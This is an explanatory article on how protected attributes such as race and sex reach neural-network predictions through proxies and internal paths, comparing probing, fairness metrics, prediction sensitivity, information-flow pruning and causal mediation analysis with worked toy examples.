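# How protected attributes flow through neural networks to their predictions, and whether cutting the paths works

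## What does it mean for a protected attribute to flow through a neural network?

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that should play no part in a decision. Employers, lenders and hospitals increasingly use neural networks to rank applicants, score borrowers and read scans, and they often withhold the attribute from the network for that reason. The predictions can still depend on it, because other inputs correlate with it. Each layer computes new quantities from those inputs, and the correlation can persist through to the prediction. Researchers describe this as the attribute flowing through the network. The metaphor can be misleading, because an attribute can be clearly present in the middle of a network without influencing the prediction, and two strong influences can cancel each other out. From here on, Z stands for the protected attribute.

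### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the attribute's column from the data fails when the remaining columns still reveal the attribute, whether or not anyone has noticed. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls the deletion "fairness through blindness" and the problem redundant encoding. Its best-known example is redlining, which predates machine learning. Lenders denied or limited services in particular neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were people of colour or poor, so the address served as a substitute for the missing column. A feature that correlates with the attribute in this way is called a proxy. It can be a single item, such as the first name on a résumé, or a combination, such as a person's browsing history, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out.

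Image data has no column for race that could be deleted. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict a patient's race from X-rays, then looked for a proxy that could explain the predictions. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing). Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. For mammograms, breast density reached 0.54, and density and age together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the image itself. These obvious candidates therefore explain little of the networks' ability to predict race.

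Text can also contain proxies for protected attributes. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and varied only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Language models recovered ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Declared languages alone were enough to recover ethnicity, while recovering gender took a combination of fields. One model's gender score was 0.474 with languages only, 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering also added, and 0.980 with all four fields.

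Redacting the language field as well might help, at least for ethnicity, but Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never tested the other fields without them. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) did so with 620 résumés that all listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight models still identified the intended background 76% of the time overall. The rate was 100% for explicit cues and between 9% and 69%, depending on the model, for faint ones. However, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that ethnicity was only weakly recoverable from German résumés after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, while gender remained strongly recoverable.

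### Layers, weights and paths

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates the arithmetic with a toy hiring network that has three inputs (interview score, gender coded as 0 or 1, and years of experience), two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a separate number, called a weight, and adds up the products. It then applies an activation function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The output node multiplies the two activations by its own weights and adds the products, and the applicant gets a positive decision if the total is above zero.

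A layer's representation of an input is all the activations that the input produces in that layer. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined networks whose last representation before the output has 1,024 numbers, which a final prediction layer weights and adds. A path is a chain of connections from one input value, through one unit in each layer, to the output.

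A smaller network shows how an attribute can travel along such paths. It has no ReLU for now, and Z is not among its inputs. Input x1 is a proxy, with an average of 0 in group A and 1 in group B. Input x2 averages 1 in both groups. The rest is:

h1 = 0.8·x1

h2 = 0.5·x1 + x2

output = 1.6·h2 − h1

| Average of | Group A | Group B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
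| h1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| h2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| output | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| output with h1 cut off | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Both hidden units separate the groups, but the output does not, because the two paths from x1 cancel. The path through h2 contributes 0.5 × 1.6 = +0.8 to the difference in output between the groups, and the path through h1 contributes 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8. The whole network simplifies to 1.6·x2, so x1 has no effect on anyone's output.

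Suppose an engineer notices that h1 is the hidden unit that separates the groups most strongly, and cuts its connection to the output. The output becomes 1.6·h2, and the gap goes from zero to 0.8. Cutting h2's connection instead produces a gap of −0.8. Cutting both connections that leave x1 changes none of the outputs, so the gap stays at zero.

For networks without activation functions there is a general rule. Write the weights of layer k as a matrix W_k, and the differences between the groups' average inputs as a vector d. The difference in average output is then

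W_L · … · W_2 · W_1 · d,

where L is the number of layers. Constant terms drop out because they are the same for both groups. In the example W_2·W_1 = (0, 1.6) and d = (1, 0), which gives zero. Multiplying the matrices out yields a sum with one term per path: the product of the weights along the path, times the group difference in the input where the path starts. Any single term can be large while the sum is small. There are also many terms, since a modest network with 14 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units already has 14 × 32 × 32 = 14,336 paths.

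The rule fails with ReLU, because a unit whose sum is negative outputs zero, and every path through it then contributes nothing for that person. Suppose h1 and h2 use ReLU, and two people differ only in x1, which is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If both have x2 = 3, the two paths cancel as before and both outputs are 4.8. If both have x2 = −1, h2 is zero for both, so only the path through h1 is left, and the outputs are 0 and −0.8. Now suppose x1 is 0 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B, and half of each group has x2 = 3 while the other half has x2 = −1. The averages of x1 and x2 are the same as in the table, but the output gap is −0.4. A path's contribution in a ReLU network therefore depends on the input.

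Large language models use the transformer, a different arrangement of similar parts. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it, so information from an early layer stays available to later layers unless another addition cancels it. Attention heads move information between positions, for instance from a first name at the top of a résumé to the last position, where the model produces its answer. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are small networks of the kind just described, and they work on each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the stream, a path can bypass any number of layers, so there are far more paths to check than in the toy example.

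### Decodable, causally effective, visible in the output

Z is decodable at a layer if a probe, a small classifier trained on the layer's representation, predicts it better than chance. A probe on the toy network's hidden layer does so easily. An internal value has a causal effect on the output if changing it and recomputing the later layers changes the prediction. Raising h1 by 0.8 lowers the output by 0.8, but changing x1, which feeds both units, has no effect on the output, so a claim about causal effect has to specify which quantity was changed. An output gap is a difference in decisions, either between groups or between two inputs that differ only in the attribute. The intact toy network has no output gap.

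If a network's outputs differ between groups, its representation must differ too, because the later layers compute the output from the representation alone, and a good enough probe could detect that difference. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make the equivalent point in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that if a representation has the same distribution in every group, so do the decisions. A representation that differs between groups does not necessarily lead to outputs that differ. Parikh and colleagues also stress that decodability depends on both the model and the dataset. If a disease is more common in one group, a representation that contains only signs of the disease will still predict group membership to some extent.

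An experiment by Glocker and colleagues shows how little a successful probe can prove. They froze a network that detects disease in chest X-rays and trained a new final layer on it to predict race, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 across racial groups. They then did the same with a network trained only on everyday photographs and got 0.77 to 0.79. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. They therefore argue that race being decodable is a necessary but not sufficient condition for a network to use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions more generally that a probe may rely on something that merely correlates with its target, and that later layers may never use what the probe finds.

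Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, measured the mismatch layer by layer in an image transformer trained to count shapes. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one image into a run on another and records whether the prediction changes. At the position that produces the prediction, a probe could decode the count with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching changed the answer only in the last layers. At the positions of the shapes, patching in the middle layers changed the answer even though probes decoded the count poorly there. A protected attribute may therefore still affect a prediction when a probe decodes it poorly.

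In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in the language model Gemma 2 9B. They split its activations into thousands of learned features, then listed the 200 that a truthfulness probe weighted most and the 200 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Only 22 features were on both lists. Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that were only on the probe's list flipped about 6%. These two experiments show that the information a probe can decode may differ from what the output depends on, but they studied counting and truthfulness, so they don't show how often this happens for protected attributes such as race or sex.

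Some evidence links decodability to harm. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many models on medical images and compared how well each model's representation predicted age, race or sex with how unequal its error rates were between groups. The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.82 for the five combinations of diagnosis and attribute that they report. But they compared different models and did not intervene on the attribute inside any of them, so a common cause, such as a real difference in disease rates, could raise both decodability and the error gap. They also note that a model may encode demographic information without using it.

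The résumé experiments found both outcomes. Chen and Xiao's models readily recovered candidates' backgrounds, but this information had no detectable effect on screening, and any common difference from Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Tan and colleagues found clear disparities, with Chinese men most often ranked first and Indian and Malay candidates lowest. The studies differ in labour market, models and scoring, so their results do not strictly conflict. Languages may partly explain the difference. Chen and Xiao held them constant, but when Tan and colleagues varied only languages, the Chinese-associated résumé won most often in all four models they tried. Finding no effect on the output also does not rule out group differences inside the model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports internal signals that influence hiring and differ by group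 even where the model's behaviour does not directly show it.

### Measuring the gap in decisions

Four measures of the output recur in this field. The demographic parity gap compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. With Ŷ for the decision and two groups, it is

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1)|.

Equalized odds takes the true outcome Y into account. It requires that people who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one whichever group they belong to (equal true-positive rates), and likewise for people who would default (equal false-positive rates). A common measure of the violation is the larger of the two differences in these rates between groups. Medical studies tend to focus on the most harmful error. For the label "no finding", Yang and colleagues compared how often the model classified ill patients in each group as healthy.

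These measures can disagree. Suppose two groups are the same size, 40% of one and 60% of the other would repay a loan, and a lender predicts repayment perfectly. The lender satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors, but the demographic parity gap is 0.2. Closing that gap would require the lender to make errors. Parikh and colleagues cite an earlier result that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in their true repayment rates, which is 0.2 here. Which measure is appropriate depends on whether the difference in Y is legitimate, and measuring the network cannot determine that.

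The mutual information between Z and the prediction, written I(Z; Ŷ), is the number of bits by which knowing the decision reduces uncertainty about the group:

I(Z; Ŷ) = Σ P(z, ŷ) · log₂ [P(z, ŷ) / (P(z)·P(ŷ))].

Mutual information is zero exactly when the decision is independent of the group, which for yes-or-no decisions is the same as demographic parity. The perfect lender above scores about 0.03 bits. Mutual information also works for attributes with many values and for continuous scores, and it detects differences that averages miss. But it has no sign, so it does not show which group is disadvantaged.

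The toy network shows how comparing average outputs can miss differences between groups. If x2 is 1 for everyone in group A, and −1 or 3 with equal probability in group B, the average outputs are still equal. But if only outputs above 2 are approved, nobody in group A is approved, while half of group B is.

The fourth measure is the difference in output within a counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for the attribute. In the hiring network of Kim and colleagues, a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years' experience gets a positive decision, and a man with the same record gets a negative one. Group averages can hide such cases because unfair rejections and unfair acceptances can cancel out. The measure's weakness is that a network that never receives Z passes automatically if only the Z column changes. Counterfactual fairness is stricter because it also changes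 everything that Z causes, but this requires a causal model of the data, which people rarely have.

With language models, researchers write the pairs themselves. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) submitted 24,024 paired applications to each of 14 models and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen. The direction of racial bias had reversed across model generations, with significant gaps of 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points in favour of names associated with Black applicants.

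### Prediction sensitivity, an early measure

A derivative offers a shortcut to the counterfactual pair. Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, proposed prediction sensitivity, the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to the attribute:

|∂F(x) / ∂a|,

where F is the trained network and a is the attribute's place in the input x. Standard software already computes derivatives during training, so the measure costs almost nothing and yields a number for every single prediction.

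Maughan and Near tested their method on the Adult dataset, a standard test in which a model uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The predictions were considerably sensitive to both gender and race. On average, they were most sensitive to "relationship", a column with entries such as husband and wife, perhaps because it is a proxy for gender. When Maughan and Near discarded the predictions most sensitive to gender, the remaining ones were more equal between the sexes, and stricter thresholds made them more equal still. They tested only one small network on one dataset and presented the work as preliminary.

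The derivative describes only one point, and a slightly different person could have a very different value. This is a particular problem for yes-or-no attributes. For example, the term ReLU(a − 0.5) has a derivative of zero at a = 0, but the term's value rises to 0.5 when a becomes 1. The derivative's scale also varies between networks, so 0.1 may be negligible in one and large in another. *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning* (Ngong, Maughan and Near, 2020) addressed the first problem by taking the highest sensitivity among many slightly perturbed copies of the input. The results barely changed, which suggests that the tested networks were already fairly smooth.

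Proxies are the more serious problem. The measure covers only the attribute's own column, and Maughan and Near warned that a model could score low and still treat people unfairly through correlated features. After the cut, the toy network still has an output gap of 0.8, but Z is not an input, so we can't differentiate the output with respect to it. Adding a Z column with a weight of zero would give a sensitivity of exactly zero and leave the gap unchanged. Ngong and colleagues acknowledged that the measure also can't be used on text and images, where no input number stands for sex or race.

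Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, therefore revised the definition. They train a second network, A, to predict Z from the same inputs, take the absolute derivatives of both networks with respect to every input, multiply them input by input and add up the products:

|∇A(x)| · |∇F(x)|.

An input now counts to the extent that it both reveals the group and affects the prediction. In the toy network, the score is zero because x1 reveals the group but does not affect the output, while x2 affects the output but does not reveal the group. After the cut, x1 does both, and the score rises. The score can also produce false alarms, because Network A may learn correlations that are not causal, as Maughan and colleagues concede, and because taking absolute values prevents two proxies with opposite effects from cancelling.

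To test the revised measure, they counted a prediction as unfair if the model disagreed with a second model trained on data that included a copy of each person with the protected attribute flipped. High sensitivity identified these disagreements with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.70 on Adult and 0.75 to 0.76 on the recidivism dataset COMPAS, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. The benchmark is itself rough, though, because the flipped copies kept the original values of all proxies for the attribute.

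Even the revised measure treats the network as a single function from inputs to output. It cannot distinguish a network in which x1 has no influence from one in which two strong paths cancel, so it cannot show what cutting one of the paths would do. Later methods intervene inside the network. For example, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) leaves gender and race blank or neutral in the prompt and shifts a language model's activations along a direction that represents them. It then measures how the model's decisions on trials, credit, admissions and diagnoses change.

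## Can measuring information on each connection show where to cut?

Prediction sensitivity scores a network as a whole, so it can't show which connection to remove. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) instead estimated how much information each unit and connection inside the network carries about the protected attribute Z and about the true label Y. They then weakened those that carried a lot about Z relative to Y, and checked whether the predictions became less biased without losing much accuracy.

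Their motivation came from neuroscience. Addiction and depression involve biases in the brain's reward circuit, and researchers can record from many more sites in such a circuit than they can alter. Measurements that helped them choose the right sites would be valuable. Recordings of a whole circuit are rare, so the team used small artificial networks trained on biased data instead. The neuroscience motivation explains why they relied on passive observation, although someone who has a neural network can also retrain it or test each cut. They expected methods that train for fairness directly to achieve much better trade-offs.

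### Why units need to be measured together

Mutual information can be computed for a hidden unit just as it can for a decision. For two equally large groups, the mutual information I(Z; A) between the group Z and the unit's activation A ranges from 0 bits, if the activation reveals nothing about the group, to 1 bit, if it reveals the group completely.

Conditional mutual information, I(Z; A | B), is the number of bits that A adds for someone who already knows B. If A merely repeats B, it adds nothing, however informative it is by itself. But A can also be worthless alone and decisive together with B. The standard example is the exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose one unit carries a fair coin flip C, and another carries the exclusive-or of Z and C:

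| Z | First unit: C | Second unit: Z xor C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. Whichever group a person belongs to, each unit is 1 half the time, so neither unit alone reveals anything about Z. Both units together determine Z, because Z is 1 when they differ and only then. In symbols, I(Z; Z xor C) = 0, but I(Z; Z xor C | C) = 1 bit.

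If a later unit recombines the two, measuring units one by one would detect Z in the input and the output but not in this layer. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019), by Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, introduced a measure that avoids such gaps. It is called M-information flow, where M is any "message" being tracked, such as Z or Y. In the version for neural networks, a unit carries flow about M if its activation is informative about M given the activations of some set of units in the same layer. The set can be empty, so units that are informative alone also count. The 2019 paper proves that if the output depends on M, at least one path from input to output carries flow about M on every connection.

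However, an engineer who trusted the measure behind this guarantee might blame a unit that has nothing to do with the protected attribute. The coin flip, for example, also gets one bit of flow because it completes the exclusive-or, even though nothing computed it from Z. In *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) call such a unit an orphan, meaning that information about the message flows out of it but not into it.

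### Turning the definition into a number

To rank units, Venkatesh and colleagues needed an amount rather than a yes or no. They took the largest value over all sets:

F_Z(V) = max over S of I(Z; A_V | A_S),

where V is the unit, A_V is its activation and S is any set of other units in its layer. The maximum credits a unit with what it adds in the most favourable combination. The number of combinations doubles with every unit in the layer. A unit in a layer of six has 32 possible sets to check, and a unit in the 1,024-number representation of the chest X-ray networks has 2 to the power of 1,023. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, ran into the same problem with a related measure. Checking every subset of 20 hidden units took about 24 hours on a desktop computer, while a shortcut that discards one unit at a time took about 30 seconds and nearly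 always found the best subset or one close to it.

All connections leaving a unit carry the same activation, scaled by different weights, so they contain the same information. To distinguish them, Venkatesh and colleagues multiplied the unit's flow by the size of the connection's weight:

F_Z(E) = |w(E)| · F_Z(V).

They call this step "admittedly heuristic" and justify it by saying that a connection with a larger weight has more influence on the unit it leads to. But the product is no longer a number of bits, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any prediction, yet the weighted flow on the outgoing connections falls to a tenth of its previous value.

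The information itself has to come from data. Conditional mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate, so the team kept Z and Y binary and balanced, which allows a simple method. They trained a classifier to predict Z from the activations of a unit or set of units, and measured its accuracy a on new data. Fano's inequality, which relates the error rate of a guess to the uncertainty that remains, then gives a lower bound:

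I(Z; A) ≥ 1 − H(a), where H(a) = −a·log₂ a − (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a).

For an accuracy of 80%, H is 0.72, so the activations contain at least 0.28 bits about Z. At 90% the bound is 0.53 bits, and at 50%, which is guessing, it is zero. The conditional version follows by subtraction:

I(Z; A | B) = I(Z; A and B together) − I(Z; B).

If a classifier reaches 80% with unit B and 90% with both units, A adds an estimated 0.53 − 0.28 = 0.25 bits.

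The classifier is a probe, so the measured flow on a unit reflects what that particular probe can decode from it, alone or combined with other units. On Venkatesh and colleagues' synthetic data, a linear classifier did very poorly because the relationships were nonlinear, so they had to use one with curved boundaries. The subtraction adds another source of error, since the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. The difference was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, and they then set it to zero.

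### Choosing what to prune

Pruning normally means deleting weights. Venkatesh and colleagues mostly used "soft pruning", which shrinks the selected weights step by step towards zero and so traces how accuracy and bias change along the way. They selected units, connections or whole paths by the ratio of flow about Z (bias flow) to flow about Y (accuracy flow):

- A unit's score is F_Z / F_Y, and pruning it weakens all its outgoing connections.
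- A connection's score is |w| · F_Z / F_Y.
- A path's score is the lowest score of any connection on it, and the path with the highest score goes first.

A path's score is the lowest score among its connections. A path with connection scores of 3.0 and 0.2 scores 0.2, so a path with 0.9 and 0.8 is cut first. Dividing a unit's information about Z by its information about Y is meant to spare units that the network needs for accuracy, but the ratio doesn't reflect absolute amounts. A unit with 0.02 bits about Z and 0.01 about Y scores 2 and ranks above a unit with 0.5 and 0.4 bits, which scores 1.25.

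They tried this on three datasets. In the synthetic one, Z and Y were independent, and each of the three input features carried information about Y. Two of them did so only for people with Z = 1, while the third was equally informative for both groups. The network had three inputs, three hidden units and two outputs, one for each possible answer.

The second dataset was a modified version of Adult, the census data on income, with sex as Z. Networks trained on a sample in which sex and income were independent had very little bias, so the team kept 10,600 of the 48,842 records, skewed so that two thirds of the men had high incomes and two thirds of the women had low ones. A small network used education, weekly work hours and age. A larger one, with two hidden layers of three units, also used occupation and type of employer.

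The third was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network had to distinguish 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and Z was whether the digit was odd or even, again with a 2:1 skew. It had 784 inputs and five hidden layers of six units each. The team trained 100 copies of every network design, each from different random starting weights.

They reported bias as how accurately Z can be guessed from the network's output, so 50% means no bias. For yes-or-no decisions and groups of equal size, each percentage point above 50% corresponds to two percentage points of demographic parity gap.

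### What happened when they pruned

The first experiment deleted one connection at a time and compared the change in bias with the weighted bias flow that the connection had carried. If flow is a good guide, the correlation should be strongly negative, because deleting a connection with more flow should lower bias more. The appendix to the paper by Venkatesh and colleagues gives these correlations for successive layers of connections (for MNIST, the count starts after the first hidden layer):

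| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −0.47 | −0.03 | | | |
| Adult, small | −0.52 | −0.18 | | | |
| Adult, larger | −0.62 | −0.48 | −0.10 | | |
| MNIST | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

Flow moderately predicted the effects of cuts in the early layers of the small networks. Even the strongest correlation, −0.62, accounted for only 38% of the variation in those effects. Part of that correlation may reflect the size of the weights, since deleting a connection with a large weight tends to change more regardless of the information it carries. In the small networks, flow predicted worst in the last layer, probably because the two output units encode the same answer and each cut affects only one of them.

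On MNIST, the flow on a single connection barely predicted the effect of deleting it, and in the last two layers the correlation had the wrong sign. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that deleting one connection from such a large network rarely changes the output much. Their estimator may also have contributed, because to save time on MNIST they replaced the classifiers with a quick correlation-based estimate that had worked reasonably on Adult but failed on the synthetic data.

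The second experiment, which pruned several units or connections at once, went better. On the synthetic data, pruning by the bias-to-accuracy ratio lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points on average and accuracy by about 2. When the team reversed the ratio and pruned what mattered most for accuracy, accuracy held steady at first and then fell, while bias rose. The team took this as a sign of redundancy, with more biased units replacing the ones they had weakened. The reversed ratio is a useful control because it uses the same weights and changes only how the information is used. On the small Adult network, the team also pruned at random, and the results fell between those of the two ratios.

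On the modified Adult data, pruning units worked better than pruning connections, even when both weakened the same number of connections. Weakening all of a unit's outgoing connections seems more robust than picking individual ones. Pruning paths by the bias-to-accuracy ratio worked about as well as pruning connections. Pushing the selected weights past zero to the opposite sign made bias rise again.

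The MNIST networks showed similar trade-offs, although more units, connections or paths had to be removed. But much of the bias there came from classifying digits correctly. Two thirds of the even digits belonged to one class and two thirds of the odd digits to the other, so one could tell from a perfect classifier's answers whether a digit was odd or even 67% of the time. The trained networks, at about 98% accuracy, had a bias of about 65%. By the rule on error rates given earlier, closing the gap completely would require the two groups' error rates to add up to at least a third, which caps accuracy at about 83%, whichever connections one cuts. Because Z and Y were independent in the synthetic data, it had no such conflict and is the fairer test of whether flow can separate bias from accuracy.

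Venkatesh and colleagues state that they did not test the approach rigorously enough for use in real systems, and that this was not their aim. They warn that people might misuse it for fairness, although it has no formal guarantees.

### High flow without effect, and effect without flow

They also gave two counterexamples that show why such guarantees are hard to get. In the first, a hidden unit correlates strongly with Z, but all its outgoing weights are zero, so pruning it doesn't change the network's output, no matter how large its flow is.

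Weighting by |w| handles this simple case, because every outgoing connection then scores zero. It fails when the unit feeds a second unit whose outgoing weights are zero. The path score handles that case, because the weakest connection on the path scores zero. But none of the three scores detects the two cancelling paths in the earlier toy network, because none of them uses the signs of the weights.

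The second counterexample has an effect without flow. One unit carries Z and another carries a random quantity W that is independent of Z. A unit in the next layer computes the output, ReLU(Z + W). The output equals Z when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is below −1, so W acts as a gate that lets Z through or blocks it.

Low bias flow does not prove that a unit is safe to cut. Suppose W is 0 for half the people in each group and −2 for the other half. The output is then 1 for half of the group with Z = 1 and for nobody else, so the demographic parity gap is 0.5 and the output contains 0.31 bits about Z. The unit that carries W has no flow about Z, even conditional on the other unit. If an engineer removes it because it seems harmless, the gate stays open, the output equals Z for everyone, and the gap doubles to 1.

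Both examples reflect the fact that observing a system does not in general reveal what an intervention will do to it. Flow is computed from how activations and Z vary together in data, while pruning changes the network. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) prove a more specific result by comparing flow with counterfactual influence. Z counterfactually influences a connection if changing Z alone, with all other random quantities fixed, could change what the connection carries. In the exclusive-or example, Z counterfactually influences a connection carrying Z xor C but not one carrying C.

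The proof uses a network that sends Z xor C along one path and C, a fair coin flip, along another, then combines them at the end. The two signals are interchangeable in the data because each looks like a fair coin and yields Z when combined with the other. Any measure computed from the data alone must therefore score both paths equally. If it guarantees an unbroken path of information flow, it must also report flow on the path carrying C, even though changing Z would never change C. So no observational measure with that guarantee can match counterfactual influence in every network.

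Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, describe a similar problem with inputs. In their example, two course scores both equal Z + U, where U is ability, and an admission system uses only the first. The scores are identical, so the data can't show which one produced the disparity. Anyone who can run the system can find out by holding each score constant in turn. Dutta et al. therefore call what their observational measure finds a "potential" contribution, and intend the measure for decisions that nobody can rerun, such as those made partly by people.

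The 2020 paper suggests the counterfactual definition for systems that can be rerun, such as neural networks, but this definition has its own drawbacks. It flags Z xor C even if the coin has since disappeared from the network and nobody can recover Z. Like counterfactual fairness, it needs a causal model of the data when Z is not an input. It also tests only whether Z influences a connection, not whether the connection influences the prediction. Causal mediation analysis adds that second test.

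### Redundancy, and later tests of the idea

The poor result on MNIST fits a wider pattern. In larger networks many units tend to carry the same information, and the maximum over subsets gives each of them full credit. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, distinguish how many units reveal a piece of information from how many it depends on. For the second question they condition each unit on all the others, which gives the information that disappears when that unit goes. The table applies both calculations to their three basic examples, each with three units and one bit of information about Z:

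| Layer | Flow per unit (maximum over subsets) | Information lost if that unit goes |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit copies Z | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Z is the exclusive-or of all three | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Only the first unit carries Z | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The flow measure does not distinguish the two layers, even though deleting one unit loses no information in the first layer and all of it in the second. Conditioning on all other units also takes much less computation, because it needs one calculation per unit instead of one per subset. But it measures what an ideal decoder would lose, and the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights, so they may not use the remaining copies.

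Experiments on other tasks confirm that redundancy weakens the link between information and effect. Hintze and Adami built a digit classifier from ten separate parts with two hidden units each, so they knew which units did what. Their measure explained at least 75% of the variation in the damage from switching off sets of units. In a network of the same size trained in the ordinary way, which spreads information over many units, it explained at least 45%. In a language model, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that switching off a unit that distinguished function words from content words barely changed predictions, because training had spread the feature across many carriers. It recommends removing a direction, which removes the feature from all the carriers at once.

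Scores can also mislead when compared between layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked units in image classifiers by their mutual information with the correct class, then switched them off in that order. Within a single layer of a ReLU network, the more informative units generally mattered more for accuracy. But units in later layers tended to be more informative individually and also more redundant, so removing the least informative units of the whole network mostly destroyed the first layer and did more harm than removing units at random. The link between a unit's information and its importance for accuracy was also weak in networks with sigmoid activations or batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations. These tests concerned accuracy, not bias, but they suggest that units should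 be ranked within each layer when pruning by flow.

Direct follow-up on M-information flow has stayed closer to neuroscience. Mahon and Venkatesh (2023), in *Information Flows Reveal Computational Mechanisms of RNNs in Contextual Decision-making*, applied the measure to a recurrent network, which processes its input over time. The network was trained on a task where the context determines which information matters. They report that flow predicted how interventions changed the network's behaviour. This supports the original finding on a different kind of network, but one of the measure's inventors co-wrote the paper, and it does not concern fairness. *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (2025) similarly uses mutual information to find the units that relay information in recurrent networks, and checks them by switching units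 off.

Newer pruning methods still target information about the attribute but no longer search over subsets. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trains an extra classifier to predict the biased attribute from a whole layer, then looks for neurons whose removal makes that prediction harder. *CutClean* (2026) also prunes according to how well a sensitive attribute can be predicted. Because these methods score the layer as a whole, they can account for information that is copied across units or carried by combinations of them, which scoring each unit separately misses. But they still select neurons by how well the attribute can be decoded, not by causal effect.

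## Which parts of a language model carry the attribute to its answer?

Interventions can show which units affect a language model's answer, which probes and information-flow scores cannot do. Researchers run the model on two sentences that differ in one word, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with gender bias as their test case.

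The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits an effect according to the route it takes. The paper's example is a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. Because aspirin also affects the disease, the drug has a direct effect and an indirect effect through aspirin. In a trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But researchers can run a language model repeatedly on the same sentence, changing any internal value, and measure both effects for every sentence.

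### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early open language model, prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Their bias measure, y, is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For the nurse prompt, y is P(he) / P(she), and a value of 1 means the two pronouns are equally likely.

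In their example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and y was 13.1. The total effect of the edit is the relative change:

total effect = y(edited sentence) / y(original sentence) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93.

Measuring how much of this passes through a single unit takes three runs:

1. Run "The nurse said that" and record y.
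2. Run "The man said that" and store the unit's activation at the word "man".
3. Run "The nurse said that" again, but overwrite the unit's activation at "nurse" with the stored one. The later layers compute their results from the altered value, and the pronoun probabilities change accordingly.

With z for the unit, the two partial effects are:

indirect effect = y(original sentence, z from the edited run) / y(original sentence) − 1

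direct effect = y(edited sentence, z from the original run) / y(original sentence) − 1

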